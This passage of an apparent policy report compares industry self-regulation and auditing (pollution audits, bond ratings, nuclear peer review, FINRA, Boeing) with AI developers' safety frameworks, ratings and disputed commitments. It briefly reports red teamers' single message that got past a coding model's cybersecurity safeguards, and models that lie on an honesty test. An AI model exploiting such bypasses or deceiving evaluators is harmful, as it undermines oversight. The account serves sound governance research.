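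The penalty records from the audit experiment suggest why extreme violators matter so much. When an inspector finds a mild violation, the plant rarely faces a serious penalty. The experiment changed the number of inspections but not the penalties, and this regulator did punish the worst offenders, so the results don't show that finding problems is useless without punishment. They support the narrower conclusion that extra checks achieve little if they mostly find problems that carry no serious consequence.

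Discretion also had different effects in the two experiments. It helped to corrupt the reports when plants could choose their auditors, but made enforcement more effective when the regulator could choose which plants to inspect. Outside evaluators of AI may likewise need freedom to investigate whatever looks most dangerous, even under rules that stop a developer from picking its evaluator.

### Penalties in a race

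AI developers may be racing one another for a prize, unlike the Gujarat plants. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* describes an experiment in which 338 people played in pairs as rival technology companies. In each round, a player chose between safe development, which advanced the company one step, and unsafe development, which advanced it one and a half steps and paid more. The player ahead at the end won a prize worth £2, but a winner who had played unsafely risked a setback that wiped out everything earned in the race. For someone who had played unsafely in every round, that risk was 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group.

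Raising the risk that players would lose everything had at most a small effect on how often they chose unsafe development. A higher risk should make players more careful, just as bearing a larger share of harm should make a developer more careful. In the comparison that the researchers had registered in advance, players chose unsafe development 56 percent of the time whether the risk was 60 or 90 percent. The figure was 64 percent when the risk was 10 percent, but that comparison is weaker. The researchers added this group later, its members came from a different mix of countries, and the difference was not statistically significant in regressions that controlled for nationality and other characteristics.

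The evidence that players responded to their rivals is stronger in some analyses than in others. In the main analysis, players who had just played safely had roughly twice the odds of switching to unsafe development if their rival had just played unsafely. In the regression the researchers had planned in advance, the odds were only about a third higher, and the result narrowly missed statistical significance.

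Players risked only a few pounds, so a company might react quite differently to a large fine. But the risk level had only a small effect, which is a reason to be careful with the inequalities used so far. They rest on the assumption that a decision-maker weighs a penalty in proportion to its size, and these players apparently did not.

### Bias that auditors do not notice

Auditors in Gujarat who wrote down readings without taking them knew the readings were false. Financial incentives may do less to correct bias in ambiguous cases, where an auditor can favor the client without realizing it.

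Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010), in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, gave five deliberately ambiguous accounting problems to 139 professional auditors at a Big Four accounting firm. Half read that the company had hired them, and half that they were working for an outside investor. Those working for the company approved its accounting 29 percent of the time, compared with 21 percent for the others. The gap is modest, but these auditors had reasons to be careful. All of them had recently come from Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that shut down after a conviction for obstructing justice, and the consent form they signed was titled "Auditor independence and bias."

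A second experiment tested whether paying for accuracy could remove the bias. The 112 participants, who were not professional auditors, played buyers and sellers of a fictional company or the agents advising them. After advising their clients, the agents gave the researchers a private estimate of the company's value. They earned an extra $3 if it came within $3 million of the $14 million a panel of experts had settled on. Sellers' agents put the value at $17.6 million on average and buyers' agents at $9.8 million.

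This gap did not differ significantly between agents paid a fixed fee, agents who shared in their client's gains and agents who hoped for future business. The agents knew their role had influenced them but underestimated how much. Buyers' agents thought it had lowered their estimates by about $130,000, but those estimates were $4.2 million below the experts' figure.

In a third experiment, every agent received a fixed fee, and the researchers varied how well agents knew their clients. Agents who never met their clients seemed less biased than the rest, but the difference could have been due to chance. Knowing which side they were on may have been enough to bias the agents.

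In Gujarat, by contrast, fixed fees and accuracy payments were part of a package that made reports far more honest. The results probably differ mainly because the errors were of different kinds. An instrument reading leaves little room for self-deception, so an auditor who misreports it usually knows the report is false and can stop when lying is no longer profitable. The agents in the laboratory apparently believed their own estimates. They also began as advocates for one side, unlike randomly assigned auditors, and the $3 reward was small.

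Judging that a frontier model falls just below a danger threshold is more like valuing a company than reading an instrument. If the laboratory results apply here, paying evaluators a flat fee will not make them impartial as long as they think of the developer as a client. A developer's own safety staff would have the same problem, since they work for the company whose model they are judging.

### From factories to frontier models

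The Gujarat auditors reported to an agency that could cut off a plant's electricity, whereas an AI developer's red team usually reports to the executives who want to launch the model. Better incentives could make evaluators' findings about AI models more accurate, but the pollution results suggest that developers would change their behavior mainly if the findings reached someone who could penalize them.

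Measurement is the biggest obstacle to copying the scheme, because paying for accuracy requires an agreed right answer, which AI evaluators often lack. The limit for particulate matter was 150 milligrams per cubic meter, and a second team with the same equipment could check a reading against it. But OpenAI's biology threshold depends on whether a model gives a novice "meaningful" help, and two honest evaluators can disagree about that.

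Back-checks are easier to transfer to AI. A second team could rerun a random sample of a developer's tests on the same version of the model. The comparison would be cleaner in one respect than in Gujarat, because a plant's emissions could change in the days between two visits. Repeating the tests would expose invented or selectively reported scores, but not a test that fails to measure the danger.

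The AI industry is also much smaller. Gujarat had hundreds of plants, and 42 audit firms worked in the experiment's first year, so random assignment was practical and no single plant provided much of an auditor's income. With only a few frontier developers, an evaluator that lost one client could lose much of its income. Evaluators also need time to learn a developer's systems. For complex businesses, Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for longer than a year. They add that auditors can have a stronger reason to protect their reputations in a market with few of them. But they say recent American experience, including the failures of credit rating agencies, shows that reputation is not enough without oversight.

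Proposals for AI auditing often let developers keep paying their auditors but try to limit the harm this does. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends public registers of conflicts of interest, waiting periods before staff move between an auditor and a developer, and limits on the other services an auditor may sell. Where developers pay auditors directly, it suggests that publishing the audit's terms may improve quality. Under the checklist in *Audit Cards* (2025), evaluators would disclose how they earned their fee and whether they had any incentive to find flaws.

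Disclosure helps readers decide how far to trust a report, but the Gujarat evidence gives some reason to doubt that it would make auditors report honestly. The regulator there already knew that plants paid their auditors, and the rules already limited how long an audit firm could serve one plant, yet false reports were common. The reform that reduced them stopped plants from choosing and paying their own auditors. Proposals for governments to assign AI evaluators would partly do the same.

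## What happened in other industries that audited or policed themselves

The Gujarat experiment covered two years of audits in one Indian state. Some industries have policed themselves for decades, through disasters, new rules and changes in who paid. Their companies were not randomly assigned to different rules, so other causes could explain much of what happened. Two cases still allow a fairly clean comparison, one between chemical companies inside and outside a voluntary program, the other between two agencies rating the same bonds.

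### A chemical industry code without penalties

In 1984 a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. By 1990, 58 percent of the American public had an unfavorable view of the chemical industry, up from 40 percent in 1980. Most people did not distinguish one chemical company from another, so even careful companies were losing public trust. In 1989 the Chemical Manufacturers Association, whose roughly 180 members made most of the industry's output, adopted a program called Responsible Care and required every member to join.

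The program's codes listed more than 100 management practices. Companies had to keep reducing waste, but the codes did not specify by how much. Each company assessed its own progress every year, its chief executive signed the result, and no outsider had to check it. One of the association's board members called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist." The association could revoke a company's membership but had never done so for poor performance, and antitrust law limits how far competitors may punish one another.

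In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), King and Lenox tested whether the chemical industry's Responsible Care program worked. They used the reports on toxic releases that American factories must file with the government, covering 3,606 facilities and about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity, so that a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol, and compared each plant's emissions with the level expected for a plant of its size in the same line of business.

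Companies that joined were dirtier than others in their sector, and in the main analysis they then improved more slowly than non-members. The difference was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox controlled for each company's fixed characteristics, but that method depends on the few companies that joined or left after 1990. The data are therefore weak evidence that the program slowed its members' improvement, but better evidence that it did not speed it up. Members may also have made progress that emissions data don't measure, such as preventing accidents.

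The industry cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the decade. Members improved at the same pace after 1990 as before, while non-members improved faster, possibly because the program drew public attention to them. King and Lenox call membership a potential "smoke screen" because outsiders struggle to tell clean companies from dirty ones when every member has the same badge. A dirty company can therefore join for protection and expect to bear a smaller share of the harm it causes.

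The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling viewed Responsible Care more favorably in its 2011 report, citing research that credited the program's success to executives of leading firms, who put pressure on laggards at industry meetings. But the association was already holding thousands of meetings a year in the 1990s, when King and Lenox found no benefit. Responsible Care later added mandatory compliance and auditing, according to the trade magazine Chemical Processing, so King and Lenox's results apply to the original version, which had neither.

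### Bond ratings after issuers began to pay

A credit rating agency grades how likely a borrower is to repay a bond. Moody's began charging the companies that issue bonds in 1970, while Standard and Poor's (S&P) kept charging investors until July 1974. For four years, the two agencies rated the same bonds but had different paying customers.

*Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2011) compared Moody's and S&P's ratings of corporate bonds issued between 1971 and 1978. Before S&P switched from charging investors to charging issuers, as Moody's already did, it rated the same bonds lower than Moody's on average. Afterwards, S&P's ratings rose until the difference disappeared. The average increase was about 20 percent of a rating category, equivalent to moving one bond in five up a full category. The higher ratings lowered interest rates by roughly a tenth of a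 percentage point, which saved an issuer about $51,000 a year in 1974 dollars.

Jiang and colleagues found that S&P's ratings rose only where the conflict of interest was greater, on bonds that were likely to bring in higher fees or had lower credit quality. If S&P had revised its general methods, its ratings should have risen for all kinds of bonds, and if it had simply become more optimistic about the economy, Moody's ratings should have risen too.

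The comparison doesn't show which ratings were more accurate, since S&P might have been too harsh before 1974. Mählmann (2011), in *Is There a Relationship Benefit in Credit Ratings?*, provides some evidence on accuracy. Companies that had worked with an agency for longer received better ratings than similar companies but did not default less often. Investors seem to have noticed, because they paid less for those companies' bonds.

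The Progressive Policy Institute's *Credit Rating Agencies Sending a Clear Signal* (2020) defends issuer-pays ratings, arguing that they are less biased than ratings paid for by investors or sponsored by governments. Part of its evidence is that, among the mortgage securities at the center of the 2008 financial crisis, those with higher ratings defaulted less often over ten years. But agencies can rank securities in the right order and still rate all of them too highly. An AI evaluator could make the same mistake by correctly identifying the more dangerous of two models and then approving both.

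Charging investors does not guarantee honest ratings either. *Conflict of Interests in Investor-paid Credit Ratings* (Fazeli, 2020) found that Egan-Jones, an investor-paid agency, tended to upgrade bonds that offered higher yields. Regulations require some investors to hold more capital against low-rated bonds, so those investors benefit when a risky, high-yielding bond gets a good rating. AI developers' business customers might likewise prefer a lenient evaluator if they need a certificate to satisfy their own regulators. The Gujarat reform avoided both problems by paying auditors from a central fund.

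### Peer review of nuclear plants

The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979 threatened every American company that ran a nuclear plant. That December, those companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), a nonprofit that inspects their plants. All of them have belonged to it since.

At the time of the National Commission's report, INPO inspected each site every two years. A team of about 20 people spent two weeks studying the plant's data and then two weeks at the plant. A third were permanent inspectors, a third were on loan from the industry for 18 to 24 months, and the rest came from other companies' plants for that one inspection. INPO then gave the site a grade from 1, the best, to 5.

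Once a year, INPO's president met privately with the companies' chief executives and revealed every plant's grade. Any executive whose plant had received a 4 had to explain it on the spot. A 5 meant a shutdown, but INPO had not given a 5 since the late 1980s.

The second consequence was financial. Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), a mutual insurer owned by the companies it covers, pays for damage at the plants and charges lower premiums for those with top grades. It also requires members to belong to INPO or show that they have equivalent oversight, and no company has tried the alternative. Since Three Mile Island, the federal Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has required at least $1.06 billion of on-site property insurance at each reactor site. A company that left INPO could therefore lose insurance it needs to operate.

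The third consequence was the NRC's power to close a plant. In December 1984 INPO's inspectors began reporting serious problems at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, where employees were sleeping on the job. INPO sent more inspectors and sterner letters, but was not satisfied with the company's response. Its concerns eventually prompted the NRC to order a shutdown. An industry panel convened by INPO then condemned the company's plan to restart, and several top executives lost their jobs.

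INPO now has a budget of about $110 million a year, mostly from members' dues, and about 375 staff, including those on loan. It matches industry salaries, which helps it avoid the shortage of expertise common among government inspectors. It does not lobby for nuclear power, whereas the Chemical Manufacturers Association was founded to protect its members from harmful regulation.

The safety record of US nuclear plants is good. The NRC's *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety*, published in May 2026, puts workers' collective radiation dose and the rate of industrial accidents near their lowest levels ever, although emergency shutdowns increased in late 2023 and early 2024. INPO wrote that part of the report. Every operator joined INPO while the NRC was regulating the same plants, so there is no comparison group to show how much of the improvement INPO caused.

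Outsiders cannot judge INPO's work plant by plant because it keeps its evaluations confidential so that staff will speak frankly. The Union of Concerned Scientists (UCS) has criticized some of INPO's inspections as too lenient and asked whether industry funding makes it less impartial. UCS also examined more than 200 problems reported at the plants it was monitoring between November 1996 and January 1998. Workers, NRC inspectors and equipment failures had revealed the problems, and the plants' internal auditors had found none of them. UCS is a longstanding critic of the industry and monitored only some plants, but the result suggests that INPO's success did not depend on strong internal audits.

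People disagree about how much INPO needs the regulator. The blogger Devanney thinks its inspectors far outperform the NRC's and credits the financial ties among the companies, which would have to help pay for one another's accidents. King and Lenox, drawing on a history of INPO by Joseph Rees, emphasize the NRC's ability to punish companies that ignored INPO. Peach Bottom supports King and Lenox, since INPO complained for years but that was not enough until the NRC closed the plant.

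The National Commission describes two failures of self-regulation. In 2004 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) let large investment banks assess their own risks under a voluntary program. Its chairman ended the program in 2008, calling it "fundamentally flawed." Electric companies also adopted a voluntary plan for storing toxic coal ash, and regulators stepped back. In 2008 a dam in Tennessee gave way and released more than a billion gallons of the ash.

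gHale (2026) reports in *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed* that the NRC wants to remove requirements it considers outdated and make its rules more flexible, including for existing plants. If the proposal takes effect and INPO's standards hold up under a less demanding regulator, Devanney's explanation will look stronger.

### A private regulator for stockbrokers

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) oversees about 3,200 American brokerage firms and the 630,000 people registered to work for them. It is a private nonprofit, but firms that deal with the public generally have to join, so expulsion can end a firm's business. Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, has proposed a similar body for AI.

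FINRA's *2025 Annual Financial Report* (2026) describes an organization funded mostly by fees on its member firms. FINRA must file every new fee with the SEC, which also examines its budget, governance and pay. Its board includes industry and public representatives. FINRA may spend fines only on certain purposes, such as investor education and better technology for oversight, which reduces any temptation to fine firms to cover its running costs.

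In 2025 FINRA expelled one firm, suspended four, barred 187 people from the industry and suspended another 235. It also ordered firms and individuals to pay $17.1 million in restitution and referred 1,729 cases to other authorities. FINRA's *Report on Use of 2025 Fine Monies* lists $74.2 million in fines for the year, an average of about $23,000 per member firm. The amounts varied widely between firms, but the average is small for an industry this profitable. FINRA returned $150 million to its members in rebates, about twice the total fines, after high trading volumes raised its income.

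Critics point to a long decline in enforcement. InvestmentNews' *FINRA last year continued its decline in regulatory actions against broker-dealers* (2026) cites an analysis by the law firm Eversheds Sutherland, which counted 431 disciplinary cases in 2025, 22 percent fewer than the year before. The drop could reflect weaker enforcement, better behavior, or more problems being settled informally, which FINRA has encouraged. FINRA's income from "fines and other" items rose from $65.4 million to $77.6 million, so penalties did not fall with the number of cases.

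FINRA's board must have more public governors than industry ones, but the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* notes a worry about "composition drift," in which the public members develop conflicts of interest. Nobody knows how brokers would have behaved under direct SEC supervision alone. But FINRA's record does show that an industry-funded body can expel its members when the law makes membership necessary and a public agency supervises the body.

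### Boeing employees acting for the regulator

An American aircraft maker cannot sell a new airliner until the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies it. Under a program that Congress mandated, the FAA delegates some of the checking to manufacturers. Boeing pays the salaries of the authorized representatives who judge, on the FAA's behalf, whether its designs meet FAA requirements.

In October 2018 and March 2019, two new Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, killing 346 people. In both cases a flight-control system called MCAS had repeatedly pushed the plane's nose down. Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure investigated for 18 months and published their findings in *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020).

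Boeing's internal checks picked up warning signs. In a flight simulator, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated by mistake, and described the condition as "catastrophic." Federal guidelines assume pilots respond within four seconds. According to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, Boeing did not give this result to the FAA, its customers or MAX pilots. The committee acknowledged, in a passage quoted by Business Jet Traveler, that Boeing was not required to do so. In 2016 an authorized representative raised concerns inside the company but did not pass them on to the FAA, and Boeing did not adequately change the design.

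Boeing had a commercial reason to avoid drawing attention to MCAS. Good Morning America reported that the House committee concluded Boeing avoided presenting MCAS as a new system because doing so would have brought closer scrutiny and more pilot training. Replacing Boeing's representatives with government staff might not have solved the problem. Axios' *House report says errors at Boeing and FAA led to 737 MAX crashes* (2020) recounts that FAA managers overruled their own technical experts "at the behest of Boeing."

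Boeing and the FAA both suggested that the certification had complied with the rules. The committee replied that two crashes of a compliant airplane proved the rules inadequate. Stephen Dickson, then head of the FAA, denied that the system was broken but conceded that it could improve.

An inquiry into a disaster cannot show how often delegation works, and delegation can evidently coexist with a strong safety record. Seven years before the first crash, the National Commission praised the FAA's use of manufacturers' engineers as a good example of shared expertise. It also noted that major airline accidents had fallen from 14 or 15 a year in the 1950s to four or five by 1991, even though the number of flights had grown at least tenfold.

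Boeing also had a great deal to lose from a crash, and it later faced lawsuits and the grounding of its best-selling jet. Yet the committee found that the MAX's chief project engineer had approved MCAS without fully understanding it. Even a company that bears most of the harm will release a product if its managers believe that more work would barely reduce the danger. Penalties work only if decision-makers know about the danger, which is an argument for requiring companies to send alarming test results to the regulator.

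### What separated the better records from the worse

| | Who paid | Who set the standard | What a bad finding cost | Did firms share the damage from one another's failures? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemicals, 1990s | Each company, for its own assessment | The trade association | Little beyond pressure from peers | Yes, through the industry's reputation |
| Credit ratings | The company issuing the bond | The rating agency | Higher interest for the issuer, and possibly a lost client for the agency | Very little |
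| Nuclear power | All operators, through dues | INPO, on top of the NRC's legal requirements | Embarrassment, higher premiums and sometimes a shutdown | Yes, through insurance and public opinion |
| Securities | Member firms, through fees | FINRA, under SEC supervision | Fines, suspension or expulsion | Partly, through investors' confidence |
| Boeing 737 MAX | Boeing | The FAA | Redesign, more pilot training or delay | Little; most of it fell on passengers, airlines and Boeing |

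The industry paid for the checks in all five cases, so funding cannot explain the differences by itself. A nuclear operator pays INPO but can't easily replace it with a more lenient inspector, and a brokerage firm can't choose an alternative to FINRA. Bond issuers, however, can take their business to whichever rating agency treats them well. An industry-funded evaluator of AI models would be in a much stronger position if developers had to use it and could not choose a rival.

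Shared damage alone is not enough either, since chemical companies suffered from one another's accidents as much as nuclear operators did. Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, points out that when the whole industry bears the cost of a failure, each company is tempted to leave prevention to the others. INPO's grades counteract that temptation because a poorly run plant pays a higher premium and its chief executive has to answer to the other chief executives. INPO's small size also helps, since it has only 22 members, few enough to meet in one room.

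There are even fewer frontier AI developers than nuclear operators, but two differences make the nuclear example hard to copy. A meltdown destroys the operator's own reactor, while a developer can keep selling an AI model after it has helped someone attack a third party. King and Lenox note that government regulation limited economic competition among nuclear operators. A plant that closed for repairs did not usually lose customers to a rival, whereas an AI developer might if it delayed a model by six weeks.

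## Scores, trackers and surveys of AI companies' safety practices

Outsiders who rate AI developers mostly read what the companies publish and compare it with a standard or with the companies' earlier promises. They can rarely repeat an auditor's measurements, as engineering colleges could in Gujarat, or see a company from the inside, as INPO's inspectors see nuclear plants.

AI companies began making voluntary commitments to the White House in 2023. In an early attempt to measure compliance, *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang and colleagues, 2025) scored 16 companies on how well their public behavior matched eight commitments. OpenAI came first with 83 percent, and the average was about 50 percent. On securing model weights, the files that contain a trained model, 11 companies scored zero. But a company with excellent security might well keep quiet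 about it and so score poorly, a problem that also affects the later ratings.

### The AI Safety Index

The broadest current rating is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). The institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, gathered evidence on nine companies up to June 3, 2026. It used published documents, news reports, safety benchmarks and a survey that five of the companies answered, and sorted the material under 37 indicators in six domains. Seven reviewers from universities and nonprofits then graded the companies. Each reviewer covered the domains they knew best and decided how much weight each indicator deserved. The overall score is the average of the six domain scores, on a scale where 4.0 is an A. Four of the domains bear most directly on internal safety mechanisms:

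| Company | Overall | Risk assessment | Safety frameworks | Governance | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | C+ | B- | B | D+ |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | C+ | C+ | C | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | C+ | C | C- | D |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | D+ | C- | D+ | F |
| Z.ai | D- (0.88) | F | D- | F | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- (0.87) | F | D- | D- | F |
| xAI | F (0.65) | D- | D | F | F |
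| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | F | F | F | F |
| Mistral | F (0.33) | F | F | F | F |

Since the previous edition, in December 2025, Meta's grade had risen and four companies' grades had fallen. Not all of these changes reflect the companies' conduct. The institute added a reviewer and two indicators, on safety incidents and military use. OpenAI's fall from C+ to C also depends on rounding, since the same score is described as a C+ in the index's text.

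The reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if their models became too dangerous. One reviewer wrote that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board." Yet Anthropic and OpenAI had recently endorsed the option of slowing or pausing frontier development, and Google DeepMind's chief executive had said he would support a pause. Their condition was that well-resourced companies in several countries, including the United States and China, stop at the same time on terms that everyone could verify, and no company offered to go first. Askell and colleagues' model predicts that companies that want to be careful but don't trust their rivals will take this position, although a company with no intention of pausing could also take it without giving anything up.

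Reviewers also found that almost no company obtains a truly independent review of its safety evaluations. OpenAI and Google DeepMind offer to pay their outside testers, but the same arrangement failed in Gujarat, where audited firms paid their auditors. OpenAI disclosed that outside testing finished only after a period of broad use inside the company, too late for the findings to affect that use.

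These grades measure disclosure as well as safety. The institute says it can't easily tell poor transparency from poor practice and has to assume official reports are truthful. Answering its survey is one of the indicators, and all four companies that ignored the survey received a D- or an F.

High marks for testing are also weak evidence of how a company acts on the results. Reviewers ranked OpenAI first for risk assessment, partly because of its external testing. Before OpenAI released its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026, testers at the UK AI Security Institute spent about ten hours developing a single message that could get past its cybersecurity safeguards. Within 200 attempts, it worked on 78 percent of a set of prohibited requests. Red teamers engaged by OpenAI found six more methods that worked on every request in a smaller set. OpenAI wrote in its *GPT-5.3-Codex System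 Card* (2026) that it didn't consider those six serious enough to block the release, because it had other layers of protection, and that it would fix them later. The decision may have been reasonable, but a grade for the breadth of testing doesn't reflect it.

The reviewers may also share a point of view. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* notes that the Future of Life Institute has long campaigned for aggressive action against catastrophic risk and that several panelists have significant concerns about advanced AI. One of them, the computer scientist Stuart Russell, said in a statement the institute published that companies were planning to release new systems "even if it's demonstrably unsafe to do so." One indicator is whether a company has endorsed a call to prohibit the development of superintelligence until there is a scientific consensus that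 it is safe. Such an endorsement is as much a political position as a safety practice. The institute keeps individual grades confidential, so readers can't see how much the reviewers disagreed.

Mistral, which came last, told Axios that the method penalizes open models. Anyone can download and modify Mistral's models, so the businesses that use them can add the safety controls they need. Mistral also argued that it is risky to let a few companies decide in private what is safe. The objection about open models is partly valid for indicators such as whether a company stops customers from removing safeguards through further training, because this is almost impossible to prevent once the weights are public. But it doesn't explain why Mistral hasn't published the safety framework it promised at an international summit in Seoul in 2024.

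### What the frameworks promise

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) covers only the frameworks, but in much more detail. It scores the 12 companies that had kept the Seoul promise from 0 to 100 percent on each of 65 criteria, adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Firm commitments earn higher scores than phrases such as "may consider."

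Anthropic scored highest with 34 percent, followed by OpenAI with 33 percent. Cohere scored lowest with 8 percent, and the median was 18 percent. Low scores are unsurprising when the standard comes from industries with decades of practice, so Stelling and colleagues also calculated what a company would score if it copied the best existing provision on every criterion. It would score 54 percent, three times the median.

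The gap was widest in governance, where a company that copied the best provisions would score 75 percent and the median score was 20 percent. Banks and nuclear operators have had risk officers and internal auditors for decades, so companies can't blame the gap on immature science. Eight of the 12 companies scored zero on having an executive responsible for risk, and seven scored zero on internal audit. All 12 scored zero on promising not to interfere with outside evaluators' findings. By contrast, ten scored at least 50 percent on explaining how they decide whether to develop or release a model. Most frameworks describe in some detail who makes that decision but include little about anyone who could independently challenge it.

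Stelling and colleagues also compared successive versions of two frameworks. Between February and August 2025, xAI replaced a commitment to let outside red teams test its safeguards with a statement that it "may" give such teams unredacted versions of its publications. It also weakened a promise to notify law enforcement immediately in some circumstances, saying only that it might. Google DeepMind's earlier framework named three internal councils with a role in safety decisions, while the later version referred only to an "appropriate governance function." Google DeepMind also removed a numerical example, AI doubling the pace of AI research, from one of its danger thresholds. Neither company clearly justified the changes, whereas Anthropic explained at length why it gave up its pause commitment in 2026.

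These scores are a better guide to how precise a company's commitments are than to how it behaves. xAI had committed to sharing evaluation results but released Grok 4 without the usual document reporting them. A company with strong internal practices but a short policy would score badly. Companies outside the leading five had the best provision on 16 of the 65 criteria, and Stelling and colleagues suggest that ambitious promises may be easier to publish when a company faces less pressure to carry them out. Stelling and colleagues disclosed that SaferAI, the nonprofit where they worked, had helped the Emirati company G42 write its framework, which finished third.

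Rankings also depend on what the researchers count. Meta scored slightly higher than Google DeepMind in this study because its framework is more explicit about how an attack might unfold and about monitoring models after release. The Safety Index's reviewers, who also considered research and testing, placed Google DeepMind well ahead. Anthropic's 34 percent is for its May 2025 policy, which it has since replaced.

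### Clauses that depend on rivals

Four frameworks make a company's obligations depend on what its competitors do. The wording below comes from OpenAI's framework and, for the other three, from Stelling and colleagues' account.

| Company | Document | Provision |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Preparedness Framework, version 2, April 15, 2025 | If a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may "adjust accordingly the level of safeguards that we require" |
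| Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Policy, version 2.2, May 2025 (since replaced) | If rivals lack equivalent safeguards and Anthropic would add little risk, "we might decide to lower the Required Safeguards" |
| Google DeepMind | Frontier Safety Framework, version 3.0, September 2025 | Google may justify a release by how little risk it adds compared with competitors |
| Meta | Frontier AI Framework, 2025 | The threshold applies only if a model "would uniquely enable execution of a threat scenario" |

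Even while Anthropic was still promising to pause, it made an exception in case rivals were careless. As conditions, it said it would acknowledge the overall level of risk and invest significantly in persuading the US government to regulate. Google's provision was new in version 3.0.

The reasoning behind these clauses is sound for a single company. If criminals can already get the same help from a rival's unprotected model, withholding another model prevents little harm. In the inequality s × d × H > G, d, the reduction in risk, is then close to zero, so waiting isn't worthwhile even for a developer that bears all the harm. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, also says that fixed thresholds could put a careful company at a disadvantage.

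Stelling and colleagues warn that relative standards could weaken safety across the industry if every company uses the others as its baseline. Suppose one developer releases a model with weak safeguards. A second relaxes its own because the added risk is small, and a third can then point to both. Each step might add little danger while the industry's standard falls a long way. OpenAI promises to stay more protective than the rival, but it could keep that promise and still move most of the way down to the rival's level. Stelling and colleagues don't document a case in which a company has invoked a clause that lets it relax its safeguards in response to a rival.

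### Three disputes over broken promises

The Midas Project, a watchdog group, runs a public tracker called Watchtower that records changes to AI companies' safety policies and apparent violations of them. In *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, Gallagher describes the group's findings and argues that companies tend not to keep commitments that conflict with releasing a model. Such a tracker is bound to find more violations at companies that make more commitments. For example, it can't record DeepSeek violating its own safety framework, because DeepSeek hasn't published one.

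The first dispute concerns GPT-5.3-Codex, which OpenAI treated as its first model with "High" cybersecurity capability as a precaution, because tests couldn't rule that level out. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires safeguards against misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developer didn't intend) before the company uses such models widely internally. The Midas Project said OpenAI hadn't put those safeguards in place. OpenAI concedes in its system card that its monitoring of internal use, which reviewed the model's activity only afterwards, would not have been adequate for the kind of safeguards report the framework describes.

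OpenAI replied that the requirement didn't apply. The framework's table describes a risk that arises "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction, but the column listing the required safeguards doesn't include that condition. OpenAI called the wording "ambiguous" and said it had meant to require the safeguards only for models with both abilities. *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) quotes a spokesperson who said the company was "confident in our compliance." Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, answered that the text didn't look ambiguous to him. Encode's founder, Sneha Revanur, is one of the Safety Index's seven reviewers, so these critics are not entirely independent of each other. The Midas Project added that OpenAI should have clarified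 any unclear rule before the release.

The critics' reading of the safeguards column is more natural, but OpenAI's has some support elsewhere in the framework, where a second table lists a misalignment report as a "potential response" to long-range autonomy. OpenAI's evidence that the model lacked such autonomy is weaker. The company admits that it has no robust test for this ability, and it relied on substitute tests and the judgment of internal experts, including its Safety Advisory Group. OpenAI therefore wrote the rule, interpreted it and decided that the model fell outside it. California law now requires large developers to follow their own frameworks, but the state attorney general's office would not say whether it was investigating.

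The second dispute is about Google. On February 12, 2026, Google released an updated version of Deep Think, a mode of its Gemini 3 model for difficult problems. The updated version scored 84.6 percent on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1 percent for Gemini 3 Pro. Google's framework calls for a new evaluation when an update brings "a material increase in performance." When the Midas Project asked whether Google had published one, a spokesperson said that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro and that the existing evaluations covered it. In a later reply, Google said that it had carried out additional safety evaluations and that they confirmed the model was safe to launch.

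A week after the Deep Think release, Google launched Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own safety documentation. Gallagher infers that Deep Think had been running on this newer model, which is plausible but unproven. Part of the jump in scores could come from letting a model work longer on each problem. But the framework's condition refers to performance, so a large enough jump would meet it whatever the cause. If Google's second reply is accurate, it tested the update but gave outsiders no way to check the results for at least a week.

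xAI's rule was the clearest of the three because it contained a number. Under its framework of August 2025, xAI could not release a model that lied more than 50 percent of the time on MASK, a test of honesty. One week later it released Grok Code Fast 1, which scored 71.9 percent. xAI's justification was that the threshold didn't apply to a model designed for coding. Gallagher replies that losing control of a model is arguably a greater danger when it acts on its own, as coding models often do. A later model, Grok 4.1 Thinking, scored 49 percent. (Gallagher calls this an honesty rate, but the comparison with the limit makes sense only if it measures lying.)

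A single score just under a limit can't show that anyone manipulated it, although it resembles the pollution readings that auditors in Gujarat invented. xAI may have trained the model to be honest enough to pass, which is the purpose of a threshold. The earlier release is better evidence because it shows that a numerical limit makes a breach easy to see but doesn't stop a company from declaring an exception.

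### What experts think about the incentives

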